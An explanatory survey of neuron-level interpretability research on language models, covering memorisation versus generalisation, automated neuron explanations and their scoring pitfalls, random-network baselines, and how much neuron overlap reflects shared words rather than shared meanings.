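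Their results also show that a model can recite a training passage without having memorised it. When the training set was very small, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the set grew, they completed a smaller share, until they completed training passages no more often than unseen ones. The remaining successes therefore came from generalisation. An investigator who finds that a neuron helps to complete a training passage still has to check whether the model could have predicted the passage without memorising it.

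None of these measurements shows where a model stores the memorised bits. Double descent in small language models is consistent with data-point features in superposition, but it could also occur with another form of storage.

### What happens during training

Morris and colleagues mainly compared models trained on different amounts of data, so their result does not establish that each model memorises until it is full and then begins to generalise. Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, saved copies of small transformers throughout training and found that the models generalised first and memorised later.

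The artificial language had 60 tokens in six categories of ten. Every sentence contained one token each from categories A, B, C, D and E, in that order, with a token from the sixth category at the start or the end. The five ordered tokens had 100,000 possible combinations, of which 50,000 appeared in training. A model that had learned the grammar perfectly, but not which combinations appeared in training, would need 20.93 bits to encode any sentence. Needing fewer bits for training sentences would be a sign of memorisation.

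At first, the loss on training and unseen sentences fell together towards 20.93 bits in networks of all three sizes. The smallest network then stayed near that level on both. In the largest, the loss fell further on training sentences and rose sharply on unseen ones, until almost every training sentence was more probable than almost any unseen one. The medium-sized network also favoured training sentences, but less strongly. The larger networks gained very little from favouring training sentences, because knowing the exact list of combinations rules out only half of them and so can reduce the loss by at most one bit per sentence.

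Morris and colleagues' figure of 3.6 bits per parameter suggests why size mattered. Recording which half of the combinations appeared in training takes about 100,000 bits. By a rough count, the three networks have 2,000, 30,000 and 200,000 parameters, so they could hold about 7,000, 108,000 and 720,000 bits. The smallest could not have stored the list, the medium one barely could, and the largest could easily. The match is probably closer than such a rough estimate justifies, because each network also needs capacity for the grammar. Still, it suggests that the two studies found the same result after long training, though the models reached it through a different order of stages. Some of Jermyn's toy networks also learned general features briefly and lost them by the end of training.

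In a related experiment, Wang and colleagues examined a category whose tokens were always followed by a token from a second category. They gave the networks an artificial token at the average position of the first category's tokens. Early in training, the largest network correctly predicted the second category after this token, so it had learned something about the whole region, not just the tokens in it. Much later, it gave the second category very little probability after the artificial token, although it still usually made the right prediction after real ones. A neuron that responds to a general category at one point in training may stop doing so after many more passes over the same data.

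These networks are tiny, and they saw the same sentences over a hundred times. Evidence from larger models is less direct. Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, studied copies of Pythia and OLMo 3 saved during training. Both are families of language models with public training histories. Pythia models began to prefer correct word forms, such as "I love books" over "I love book", by about 100 million tokens of training. The internal representations of words settled much later, after about 100 billion. But a model could prefer a common phrase like "I love books" because it had memorised it, so this early preference does not show whether the models were generalising at that stage.

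### Searching for stored facts in real neurons

*Fact Finding*, a series of posts from Google DeepMind by Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (December 2023), is the most thorough attempt to find out how individual neurons store memorised information. The team studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays, using about 1,500 athletes in baseball, basketball and American football. They isolated five feed-forward layers, containing about 50,000 neurons, that took in the two parts of a name and gave the right sport 86% of the time, but they could not work out how those layers did it.

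The parts of a name mean little separately. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but we can't infer from this that a Michael Duncan did. A purely linear network can't single out the two real players, because its responses to "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" must add up to the same total as its responses to "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan". The network needs a nonlinear step to detect which first name occurs with which surname.

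One hypothesis was that individual neurons detect whole names, with several neurons for each athlete and several athletes for each neuron, and that each neuron then supplies everything the model knows about the person. Google DeepMind's tests contradicted this in three ways:

- If each neuron worked directly from the name, the layers would not need one another's results. Cutting the connections between them made recall worse.
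- If the same neurons supplied every fact about a person, removing one should damage all those facts together. For nine facts about Michael Jordan, the damage to one fact was almost unrelated to the damage to another.
- If the neurons that passed on the sport detected the names themselves, their extra response to the right combination of first name and surname should arise within them. For the median neuron, only about 23% of it did. The rest came from earlier layers.

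The other hypothesis was that early layers scramble each name into a nearly random code, so that "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" no longer look alike, and later layers look up the code. The early layers did remove much of the similarity between names that share a part. But pure scrambling would leave no information about sport, and the researchers could predict the sport increasingly well through those same layers. Pure scrambling would also affect real athletes' names and made-up names alike, but the layers responded more strongly to the real ones. The researchers concluded that the hypothesis was false in its strict form and perhaps partly true in a looser form, which they found very hard to test.

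One neuron looked easy to describe. It was more active for baseball players than for other athletes about 89% of the time, and fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But on Wikipedia text, the neuron also fired on "External" in "External links" and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader of the post suggested that the response to "goal" might make sense, because the neuron also lowers the probability of American football, which doesn't have goalkeepers.

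The baseball neuron shows how one neuron can involve both generalisation and memorisation. It responds to a general property, playing baseball, across hundreds of names. But no rule determines which names belong to baseball players, so the model must have memorised them. When the researchers removed the part of the neuron's input that already pointed towards baseball, it still picked out baseball players 83% of the time, so it does more than pass on what earlier layers have computed. The neuron might seem to generalise when tested on new baseball stories but to memorise when tested on unknown players.

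### Must memorised facts be uninterpretable?

The next post in the Google DeepMind series argued that the failure was not surprising. It distinguishes "microfeatures", which pick out one example or a few closely related ones, from "macrofeatures", which many examples share. In a pure memorisation task, no macrofeature helps to find the answer. If one did, the model could use it to make better guesses about new cases, and the task would not be pure memorisation. The steps between question and answer therefore have no need to correspond to anything general. They can be arbitrary mixtures of microfeatures, such as a neuron whose activation is

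$$3 \times \text{(is LeBron James)} + 1 \times \text{(is Aaron Judge)} + \dots$$

Each neuron is then a lookup table, and the network's answer is the sum of many of these tables. Listing a table's entries describes the neuron exactly but explains very little.

The argument is persuasive for facts that really are arbitrary, but we cannot use it to identify a memorising neuron. As the post points out, any neuron is a lookup table over a finite set of inputs, even one that detects edges in images, but the edge detector also has a shorter description. If nobody has found a shorter description for a neuron, one may still exist. Cammarata's neuron for "pr" looked arbitrary until he decoded the web addresses. There might also be structure outside individual neurons, for example in the directions in the weights that Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature* examines.

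Most facts also involve some generalisation. English plurals usually end in "s", so a model can learn the rule and memorise exceptions such as "children". The origin of an athlete's name gives a weak clue to their sport. Nanda and colleagues call this "memorisation with rules of thumb". In such cases, only part of the computation may be interpretable.

### Neurons that memorise by design

Trained networks are hard to analyse, so it may be easier to build a memory and examine its neurons. Two groups have done this in different ways and got nearly opposite kinds of neurons.

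In *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a small network with one hidden layer that removes noise from pictures, a kind of network used to analyse image generators. They proved that if the layer has at least as many units as training images, and the images are different enough from one another, one stable solution gives each image its own unit, with the image itself as the unit's weights. In this case, memorisation produces neurons with one clear meaning each. When they trained such a network on five photographs of faces, the faces were visible in its weights. With 10,000 photographs, the weights captured patterns that many faces share. Memorised images strongly activated a few units, while new images activated many units more evenly. The researchers found the same contrast in Stable Diffusion, a widely used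 image generator.

At the other extreme, every neuron can take part in storing every fact. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) proposed constructing feed-forward blocks that hold chosen facts, instead of searching for facts in trained blocks. *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs* (Hazy Research, 2025) describes the first version of this construction, and *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a much simpler one that needs no training.

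A fact here is a pair of vectors, a key $k_i$ such as "France" and a value $v_i$ such as "Paris". The block has gated neurons, and neuron $r$ has the activation

$$\phi_r(x) = (a_r \cdot x)(g_r \cdot x)$$

where $a_r$ and $g_r$ are lists of random numbers. Only the output weights depend on the facts. For $F$ facts, they are

$$B = \frac{1}{F}\sum_i v_i\, \phi(k_i)^T$$

When a query $q$ arrives, the block outputs

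$$B\phi(q) = \frac{1}{F}\sum_i v_i \,\big(\phi(k_i) \cdot \phi(q)\big)$$

The block's output is a blend of all the stored values, weighted by how closely each key resembles the query. With many neurons, the weight is roughly proportional to $(k_i \cdot q)^2$. The matching key has an overlap of 1 with the query, while an unrelated key in 1,000 dimensions typically has an overlap of about 0.03, or about 0.001 when squared, so "Paris" dominates the blend. The block counts as having stored the fact if its output is closer to "Paris" than to any other value.

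This is an efficient way to store facts. Picking one value out of $F$ takes $\log_2 F$ bits, so any memory for $F$ arbitrary facts needs about $F \log_2 F$ bits. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), the accompanying paper, proves that the number of parameters in this construction grows at the same rate. The construction's capacity is within a factor of about ten of the capacity of blocks trained in the usual way. Garcia and colleagues leave open whether language models store facts like this.

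Even so, the construction shows that superposition alone is no evidence that a model has generalised. Its neurons have random input weights, fixed before anyone chose the facts, so each neuron responds to some extent to almost every key and strongly to an arbitrary selection of them. The keys that most activate one neuron might include France, a chess opening and a protein, which would be good reason to call it polysemantic. The block can store far more facts than it has neurons, although it reads each fact through interference from all the others. But if the pairs are arbitrary, it has learned nothing that would help with a key it has not stored.

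## Recording what a neuron responds to

To tell whether a neuron carries general features or stored text, an investigator first needs to record its activation at each token of a large body of text, along with the surrounding passage and its source. Careless recording can make a neuron look simpler or more general than it is.

### Choosing the text

The text should come from many kinds of sources, such as novels, code, news and forums, because a neuron's response to code won't show up in a collection of novels. The sample also has to be large. OpenAI's 2023 project on GPT-2 XL used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each, or 3.84 million tokens in total, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023). A random sample of this size has about a 2% chance of missing a property that occurs once in a million tokens, and about a 68% chance of missing one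 that occurs once in ten million.

Random sampling is a reasonable way to find common features, but it can easily miss a particular memorised passage, which may be much rarer. An investigator who suspects memorisation should add passages to the sample that are likely to have appeared often in training, such as software licences, famous verse and standard legal notices.

The record should also show whether each excerpt was in the model's training data. OpenAI's excerpts came from GPT-2's training data. On such excerpts, a neuron that has memorised particular licences could respond in the same way as one that detects legal language. Licences the model has never seen would distinguish the two, because only the second neuron should respond as strongly as before.

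If the training data is public, the investigator can search it. Otherwise, the usual substitute is text written after the developer collected the data. But new pages often quote old ones, so a page from this year may contain a poem that the model has memorised. New text also covers different people and events, and a neuron may fire less on it for that reason alone. It helps to compare new text with old text of the same kind, such as new licences with old licences or new football reports with old ones.

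Near-duplicates cause trouble in both groups. If a neuron fires on the page with the phone number discussed earlier, and the collection contains all 200 copies, the neuron's twenty strongest examples might all be that page, hiding its other responses. A copy can also end up in the supposedly unseen text. Searching for exact matches will not catch a copy with a different date or company name, so it is better to cluster passages that share many long runs of words and keep one from each cluster. The investigator should record the size of each cluster before discarding the copies, as evidence, because a model is more likely to memorise text that it has seen many times.

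### Why the strongest examples mislead

Most summaries of a neuron start from the passages that activate it most. This is sensible because strong activations usually affect the model's output more than weak ones, but it can miss much of what the neuron does.

Suppose a neuron responds to two features, each present at 20,000 tokens in the sample. Its activations for feature A follow a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. For feature B, the average is 3, with the same spread. About 27 tokens with feature A will have activations above 8, compared with an expected 0.006 for feature B. Anyone who reads the top twenty examples will almost certainly conclude that the neuron detects only A. However, about four in five of the tokens with activations between 2 and 4 belong to B.

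To record what a neuron responds to, researchers should divide its activation range into bands and read a random sample of passages from each, along with some passages on which the neuron does not activate. For a gated neuron, the bands should include negative activations. Each band also needs a weight, such as its share of the neuron's total activation, so that the many weak activations do not count for too much.

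One neuron produces 3.84 million numbers on a sample like OpenAI's, which are easy to store. The full record for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL would take over two terabytes at two bytes per number. Keeping a running histogram for each neuron and a small random sample of passages from each band takes less space.

### The BERT illusion

Even a consistent pattern in the strongest examples may depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Their "neurons" were the 768 components of the vector BERT's final layer produces for a marker token at the start of each sentence, not the feed-forward neurons discussed here.

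In questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 activated most on those about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, it activated most on sentences that began with a date and described historical events. In novels, it activated most on sentences in which characters took documents, business cards or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or pocket. Someone using only one of these datasets would have found a clear meaning for the neuron, but that meaning would have depended on which dataset they used.

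To see how common this was, the researchers chose 25 neurons at random and showed two annotators the ten sentences from one of four datasets that activated each neuron most strongly. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of the neurons, compared with 14% of the sets of ten random sentences. Across the datasets, the neurons averaged about 2.5 distinct patterns each. The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's activation space, so finding a pattern in a neuron's top examples didn't show that the neuron was special.

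Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of the space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together within it. The sentences that score highest along almost any direction come from one edge of the region, so they are likely to be near neighbours and have something in common. In another dataset, the highest-scoring sentences along the same direction come from a different edge and form a different group of neighbours.

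Some patterns did hold across datasets. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 27.0% of neuron-word pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages. For 5.9% of pairs, the trend ran in the same direction in both. We would expect about 3% if the two datasets were unrelated, so BERT does seem to have some directions whose meaning carries over between datasets. Most patterns did not carry over, though, so unseen text from the same source is too easy a test of generalisation. A label for neuron 221 based on Quora might predict its response to new Quora questions but fail on text from any other source.

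### Different concepts at different strengths

If a neuron responds to several concepts, the size of its activation may help show which one is present. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, tested this on labelled texts, such as news stories about sport, business, technology or world affairs. Again, the "neurons" were components of a layer's output vector. The models included GPT-2, BERT and Llama-3.2-3B.

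Researchers ranked neurons by how strongly each class of input activated them. In GPT-2, the top 30% of neurons for positive film reviews and the top 30% for negative ones overlapped by more than 60%, where two random selections would overlap by about 30%. The researchers then plotted each neuron's activations separately for each class. The plots were close to bell curves, and in the highest-ranked neurons the curves for different classes had different averages and limited overlap. In GPT-2's early layers the curves overlapped heavily, and they began to separate around layers 5 and 6.

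For each neuron and class, the researchers defined a range from the average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the activations:

$$[\mu - 2.5\sigma,\ \mu + 2.5\sigma]$$

If a class's activations formed a perfect bell curve, this range would cover 98.76% of them. To test whether the ranges mattered, they tried to make the model fail on one class while leaving the others intact. They either set a large group of neurons to zero on every input or zeroed each one only when its activation fell inside the target class's range. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points on AG-News (four news topics) and DBPedia-14 (fourteen kinds of encyclopedia article).

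| Model and dataset | Target class, whole neurons | Target class, ranges only | Other classes, whole neurons | Other classes, ranges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 87.1 | 84.9 | 15.5 | 6.3 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 81.0 | 78.2 | 15.4 | 1.5 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.4 | 93.5 | 66.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 66.3 |

Using ranges harmed performance on the target class almost as much as removing whole neurons did, and harmed the other classes less. It also did less harm to Llama's general ability to predict text. On Wikipedia passages, the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 7.0 to 12.8 when the researchers removed whole neurons chosen for AG-News, and to 8.0 when they used ranges.

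The ranges overlap considerably, however. In Llama, the method still destroyed much of the accuracy on the other classes. This can happen because, if two classes have equal spread and averages two standard deviations apart, the range for one contains about 69% of the activations for the other.

A neuron whose activations form separate bell curves may still carry only one feature. Haider and colleagues describe a Llama neuron whose middle activations came from stories about computer chips. Higher activations came from technology stories with a business angle, and lower ones from technology stories that touched on sport or world affairs. The neuron could be representing several concepts in adjacent ranges, or a single graded property that chip stories have to a middling degree. The method starts from labels that people chose, so it cannot reveal a property that no label describes, but it does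 give a good reason to read examples from every range.

### Writing and scoring explanations automatically

Samples for hundreds of thousands of neurons are impractical to read by hand, so Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI automated the work in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They gave GPT-4 the five excerpts containing a neuron's highest activations, and it wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation at each token of a set of excerpts. They scored each explanation by the correlation between the predicted and real activations, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing.

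Most explanations failed, with an average score of 0.15 according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and scores were lower in later layers. A correlation of 0.15 accounts for only about 2% of the variance in a neuron's activations. Explanations captured more than half the variance, which takes a correlation of about 0.71, for some 5,200 of the 307,200 neurons (1.7%). Cammarata's recent estimates have overtaken that percentage. OpenAI reported scores of at least 0.8 for over 1,000 neurons but found most of them uninteresting.

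A neuron may score low because it is polysemantic, because it represents one concept for which people have no word, or because GPT-4 explained it poorly, since human explanations still scored higher. OpenAI warned that even a high-scoring explanation could do very badly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes a correlation and not the mechanism. The explanation also leaves out how the neuron affects the rest of the model. For example, a neuron that fires on full stops might prepare the model for a capital letter or help it count sentences.

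Later researchers replaced the prediction of exact activations with yes-or-no tests that need less computation. In "detection", a language model uses the explanation to predict which passages contain tokens that activate the neuron. In "fuzzing", it predicts whether the tokens marked in a passage are the ones that activate the neuron. The research group EleutherAI points out that such tests are biased towards recall, because an explanation scores well for covering the cases where a neuron fires and loses little for covering too much.

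The OpenAI team found a neuron for "don't stop". Suppose such a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't", that one passage in a hundred contains "stop", and that a tenth of those say "don't stop". The explanation "the word 'stop'" would be correct for all of 100 passages on which the neuron fires, and wrong for about one of 100 random passages on which it doesn't. It would be right about 99.5% of the time, even though the neuron doesn't fire on nine out of ten passages that contain the word. The test needs difficult passages, such as ones containing "won't stop" and "bus stop".

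*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard to 300 of OpenAI's highest-scoring explanations. A neuron had to fire on all text that matched its explanation and on nothing else. The explanations' F1 score, which combines the two requirements, was about 0.56 out of 1.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) introduced PRISM, a method that gives each neuron five descriptions. It ranks excerpts of up to 512 tokens by the neuron's average activation and takes 1,000 of them, evenly spaced through the top 1%. It sorts these by meaning into five clusters, and a language model then describes the twenty with the highest activations in each. A neuron counts as polysemantic if its five descriptions differ, and probably has one meaning if they are similar. One GPT-2 XL neuron that OpenAI had listed as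 possibly monosemantic received descriptions about quantities and periods of time, personal experiences, and the words "a" and "an".

To score a description, PRISM compares the neuron's activations on newly generated text about the described concept with its activations on control text. The score is the probability that the neuron is more active on a passage about the concept than on a control passage, so 0.5 is chance. Because the text is new, this tests generalisation better than OpenAI's excerpts do. For feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL, the best of PRISM's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's single explanation.

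Scoring the best of five descriptions gives PRISM more chances of a lucky match. When the researchers assigned neurons descriptions written for other neurons, the best of five still scored 0.65. The average across all five real descriptions was also 0.65, about the same as OpenAI's explanations, and in Llama 3.1 8B it was only 0.52. So PRISM often finds one description that fits well, but the other four may add little, and five different descriptions are weak evidence that a neuron has five meanings.

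PRISM's clustering always produces five groups, even for a neuron with one meaning. It also sorts whole excerpts by subject, so it could split the excerpts for a neuron that detects the letters "bank" into finance, fishing and rivers. PRISM and *NeuronScope* are useful for suggesting what to test, but neither can find a response that is missing from its starting examples. PRISM also leaves out the lower 99% of the activation range.

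### Explainable units in untrained networks

An explanation score is meant to show that a unit represents something the model has learned, so a natural check is to run the same procedure on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same average and spread. In some versions they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when it enters the model.

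They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and scored 100 units from each autoencoder rather than the models' own neurons. In the largest model, the fuzzing scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only in a control where the same token received a new random vector every time it appeared.

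The control suggests how a random network can produce explainable units. The token "nature" normally enters the network as the same vector each time, and the fixed random weights map that vector to a similar region of activation space. A unit can respond to that region, which makes "fires on 'nature'" an accurate explanation even though the network has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random models that the scores didn't show. They used entropy to measure how widely each unit's activation was spread over different tokens. A unit that fires on only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained models, where one would expect more abstract features, but stayed low in the random models.

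The main reply to the result is also based on this. Units that respond to one token are the easiest to explain, so random networks will score highly on a test that favours easy explanations. In the forum discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a contributor summarising the views of several interpretability researchers accepted the findings as valid but attributed them partly to the automatic scoring procedure. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders learn nothing extra from trained models. They also note that scores separated trained from random networks in earlier work on one-layer transformers, and that the gap was wider in their own smallest models.

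Other tests distinguish trained models from random ones more clearly. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, found that autoencoders trained on a random model did about as well as direct readings of its activations, or worse, which suggests that they had found no meaningful abstract features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) repeated the comparison on GPT-2. Units from the random model could again score highly on detection, but retraining the autoencoder from another random start produced different units.

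The problem may be smaller for a model's own dimensions. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched for features in individual dimensions of trained and untrained models, without an autoencoder. None of 175 features reached the required score of 0.75 in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, while 11 did in an untrained Mistral 7B. An unsupervised search of the three untrained models produced a single candidate, which responded to "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding". Average scores in untrained models were between 0.60 and 0.68, still above the chance level of 0.5, because some of the similarity between token embeddings survives random weights.

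An investigator can run the whole procedure on a copy of the model with random weights and compare the neuron's score with the scores found there. If the neuron scores clearly higher, that is evidence that training produced the response. It is not evidence of generalisation, because training also produces memorised responses. A neuron that stores the text of a single licence could score very well on excerpts from the training data.

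## Separating a shared word from a shared meaning

A neuron that detects the word "bank" fires on mentions of both savings banks and river banks. Researchers could mistake this for superposition when measuring polysemanticity, or for a broad concept when looking for generalisation.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how much of the overlap in neurons' responses comes from shared words and how much from shared meanings. Sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning in all nine models they tested, but sharing a meaning also had an effect.

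### Four kinds of sentence pair

The experiment used 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, a collection of 1960s texts in which people have labelled words with their dictionary senses. For each word, Ait Hou and Hwa chose two senses that are far apart in WordNet, a database that arranges word senses in a hierarchy of categories. They then formed four kinds of sentence pair, which these invented examples illustrate:

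| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | A savings "bank" in both sentences | A savings "bank" and a river "bank" |
| **Different word** | A savings "bank" and a "lender" | A savings "bank" and a "teapot" |

For each sentence, they recorded the activations of all the feed-forward neurons in a layer at the target word. They compared two sentences by the cosine similarity of their activations, which is 1 when the two lists of activations are proportional and 0 when they are at right angles. The models ranged from BERT, with 110 million parameters, to LLaMA-2-70B, with 70 billion.

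On average across layers, sentence pairs that shared both word and meaning were the most similar in every model, followed by pairs that shared only the word, pairs that shared only the meaning, and unrelated pairs. Counting the active neurons two sentences had in common gave the same order, so the word affects which neurons fire as well as how strongly.

### The lexical contribution ratio

To compare the two effects, Ait Hou and Hwa defined the lexical contribution ratio:

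$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{word only}} - M_{\text{meaning only}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

Each $M$ is the average similarity for one kind of pair. A positive ratio means that sharing a word has more effect than sharing a meaning.

In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for pairs that shared only the word and 0.076 for pairs that shared only the meaning. The difference is 0.041, and the reported ratio of 0.45 implies that the denominator was about 0.091:

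$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{0.117 - 0.076}{0.091} \approx 0.45$$

This does not mean that 45% of the overlap comes from the word. Suppose that sharing a word adds $w$ to the similarity of a pair, and sharing a meaning adds $m$. The numerator is then $w - m$ and the denominator is $w + m$, so

$$w = \frac{0.091 + 0.041}{2} = 0.066, \qquad m = \frac{0.091 - 0.041}{2} = 0.025$$

The word accounts for nearly three-quarters of the added similarity and the meaning for just over a quarter. In general, the word's share is $(1 + R_{\text{lex}})/2$. An $R_{\text{lex}}$ of 0 means that word and meaning matter equally, and an $R_{\text{lex}}$ of 1 means that meaning adds nothing.

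These shares assume that the two effects add up. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this and found departures of less than 0.04 in every model. They call that small, but 0.04 is nearly as large as the 0.041 difference in LLaMA-2-70B, so the shares for that model are only rough.

The ratio generally falls with depth, as one would expect if a model starts from the word and gradually takes in its context.

| Model | First layer | Lowest value | Last layer listed |
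|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

The ratio falls unevenly. In LLaMA-2-13B, it drops to 0.26 by layer 10, rises back to 0.48 by layer 20 and then falls again. It stays above zero in every layer of every model, though the definition doesn't require it to.

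### How much comes from meaning

Synonyms overlapped more than unrelated words, so the neurons in a layer respond somewhat alike to different words with the same meaning (semantic compression). If the effects of a shared word and a shared meaning are additive, shared meaning accounts for about 13% of the added similarity in GPT-2's first layer and about 36% in its last.

However, some of the extra similarity between synonyms may come from grammar, because synonyms share a part of speech and unrelated words often don't. The list was 38% nouns and 62% verbs, so if the researchers drew the unrelated words from it at random, about 47% of those pairs would combine a noun with a verb. Neurons that respond to any noun, whatever its meaning, would then make synonyms look more alike than unrelated words.

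Some of the similarity between synonyms is present before the model reads any context. Ait Hou and Hwa calculated the same ratio for token embeddings. "Bank" has the same embedding whatever it means, so any two uses of it have a similarity of 1. The ratio would also be 1 if synonyms were no more alike than unrelated words, but in GPT-2 it was 0.71. A model can therefore treat "bank" and "lender" as similar without working out which kind of bank a sentence describes.

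They calculated this ratio to check whether the effect of word form is inherited from the embeddings. They argue that it isn't, because the ratio is higher in GPT-2's first layer, at 0.74, than in the embeddings. But the margin is small, and by the second layer the ratio has fallen to 0.63. In BERT and ELECTRA, the ratio is lower than in the embeddings even in the first layer. These numbers fit a simpler account in which models start with the identity of the word and then dilute it.

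### Do the pairs isolate word and meaning?

Few synonyms are exact. If "lender" is only a loose match for "bank", the comparison understates the effect of meaning and makes the ratio too high. Usable synonyms were also available for only 251 of the 407 words. Ait Hou and Hwa therefore calculated a second ratio, which needs no synonyms:

$$\frac{M_{\text{word only}} - M_{\text{neither}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

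This is the share of the full range that remains when the word stays the same but its meaning changes. It varied similarly across the layers, so poor synonyms are unlikely to explain the whole result.

The "different" meanings may also be related, which is harder to rule out. The foot of a leg and the foot of a mountain are far apart in WordNet, because one is a body part and the other a location, but the second takes its name from the first. If a neuron responds to both because both are the lowest part of something, the experiment counts a shared meaning as a shared word. Many English words have senses related in this way, so the effect of word form may be smaller than it looks. A stricter test would use only words like "bank", whose two meanings are largely unrelated.

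The age of the texts seems to matter less. Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the experiment with GPT-2, BERT and Pythia-1B on Wikipedia sentences containing 20 nouns. In every layer, sharing a word again produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. They describe the GPT-2 results as closely matching the originals, but the ratio fell from 0.98 to 0.57, compared with 0.74 to 0.29 before, so the repeat reproduced the direction of the effect better than its size. In a few late layers, synonyms were no more alike than unrelated words, which weakens the evidence for a meaning component there.

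Word order may be a bigger problem. GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA read from left to right, so when they process "bank" in "The bank of the river was muddy", their only context is "The", and their neurons cannot yet respond to "river". BERT can use the whole sentence. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, a 2026 guide to measuring how context changes a word's representation, warns that weak separation between senses in a left-to-right model does not show that the model is insensitive to context unless the researcher has controlled for the word's position.

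This may partly explain why the ratio falls further in BERT than in GPT-2. Qorib, Moon and Ng (2024), in *Are Decoder-Only Language Models Better than Encoder-Only Language Models*, found that left-to-right models did worse at understanding word meaning than a much smaller model that uses context from both directions. Ait Hou and Hwa found no significant correlation between the ratio and the word's position, but position is a crude measure of context, since ten words can precede "bank" without revealing which kind it is. Sentences such as "She rowed across the river and climbed onto the bank" would be safer to use because the clue comes first.

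### When similar activations lead to different predictions

Similarity between activations is also an imperfect measure of how well a model distinguishes two meanings. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) measured the outputs of whole layers, not feed-forward neurons, as GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B processed ambiguous words. A word's representations in two contexts differed most in the middle layers and then became more alike, while the model's predictions for the next word differed most in the final layers. Evidently, a small difference in activations can greatly change the model's predictions.

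The same problem with word order affects this study. One of its example pairs, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", is identical up to and including "bank", so a left-to-right model must have identical activations there. In other pairs, the predictions after the shared word might differ because of the preceding grammar rather than the word's meaning. Scott and colleagues did compare their results with those for reordered sentences, but only for the distance between representations in the Llama model.

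Language models can distinguish between word meanings in what they write. In *Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025), models explained the meaning of words in context with up to 98% accuracy. A model may therefore distinguish two senses of a word almost perfectly even if many of the same neurons are active for both.

Even so, shared words also influence newer models, including when the words are unambiguous. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, gave models a sentence, a paraphrase of it, and a third sentence that reused most of its words but changed the meaning. For "a black cat beside a white dog", the third sentence might be "a white cat beside a black dog". A layer passed if its representations of the sentence and the paraphrase were closer to each other than either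 was to that of the third. Layers of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 often failed, including some near the output. Models trained to measure similarity of meaning did almost perfectly when the third sentence named a different person or thing, but struggled when it changed attributes or relations.

Rizwan and colleagues also tested how easily a simple classifier could recover the original token from a layer's output. This was easiest in early layers, hardest around the middle and somewhat easier again in later layers. Performance on tests of meaning often dipped in the middle layers too. These models don't switch from word forms to meanings at any one layer, so an investigator can't use a neuron's depth to tell which of the two it responds to.

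### Neurons that distinguish senses

All these measurements describe whole layers. To classify individual neurons, Ait Hou and Hwa calculated a sense selectivity index for each neuron and each word:

$$\text{SSI} = \frac{|\mu_A - \mu_B|}{\sigma}$$

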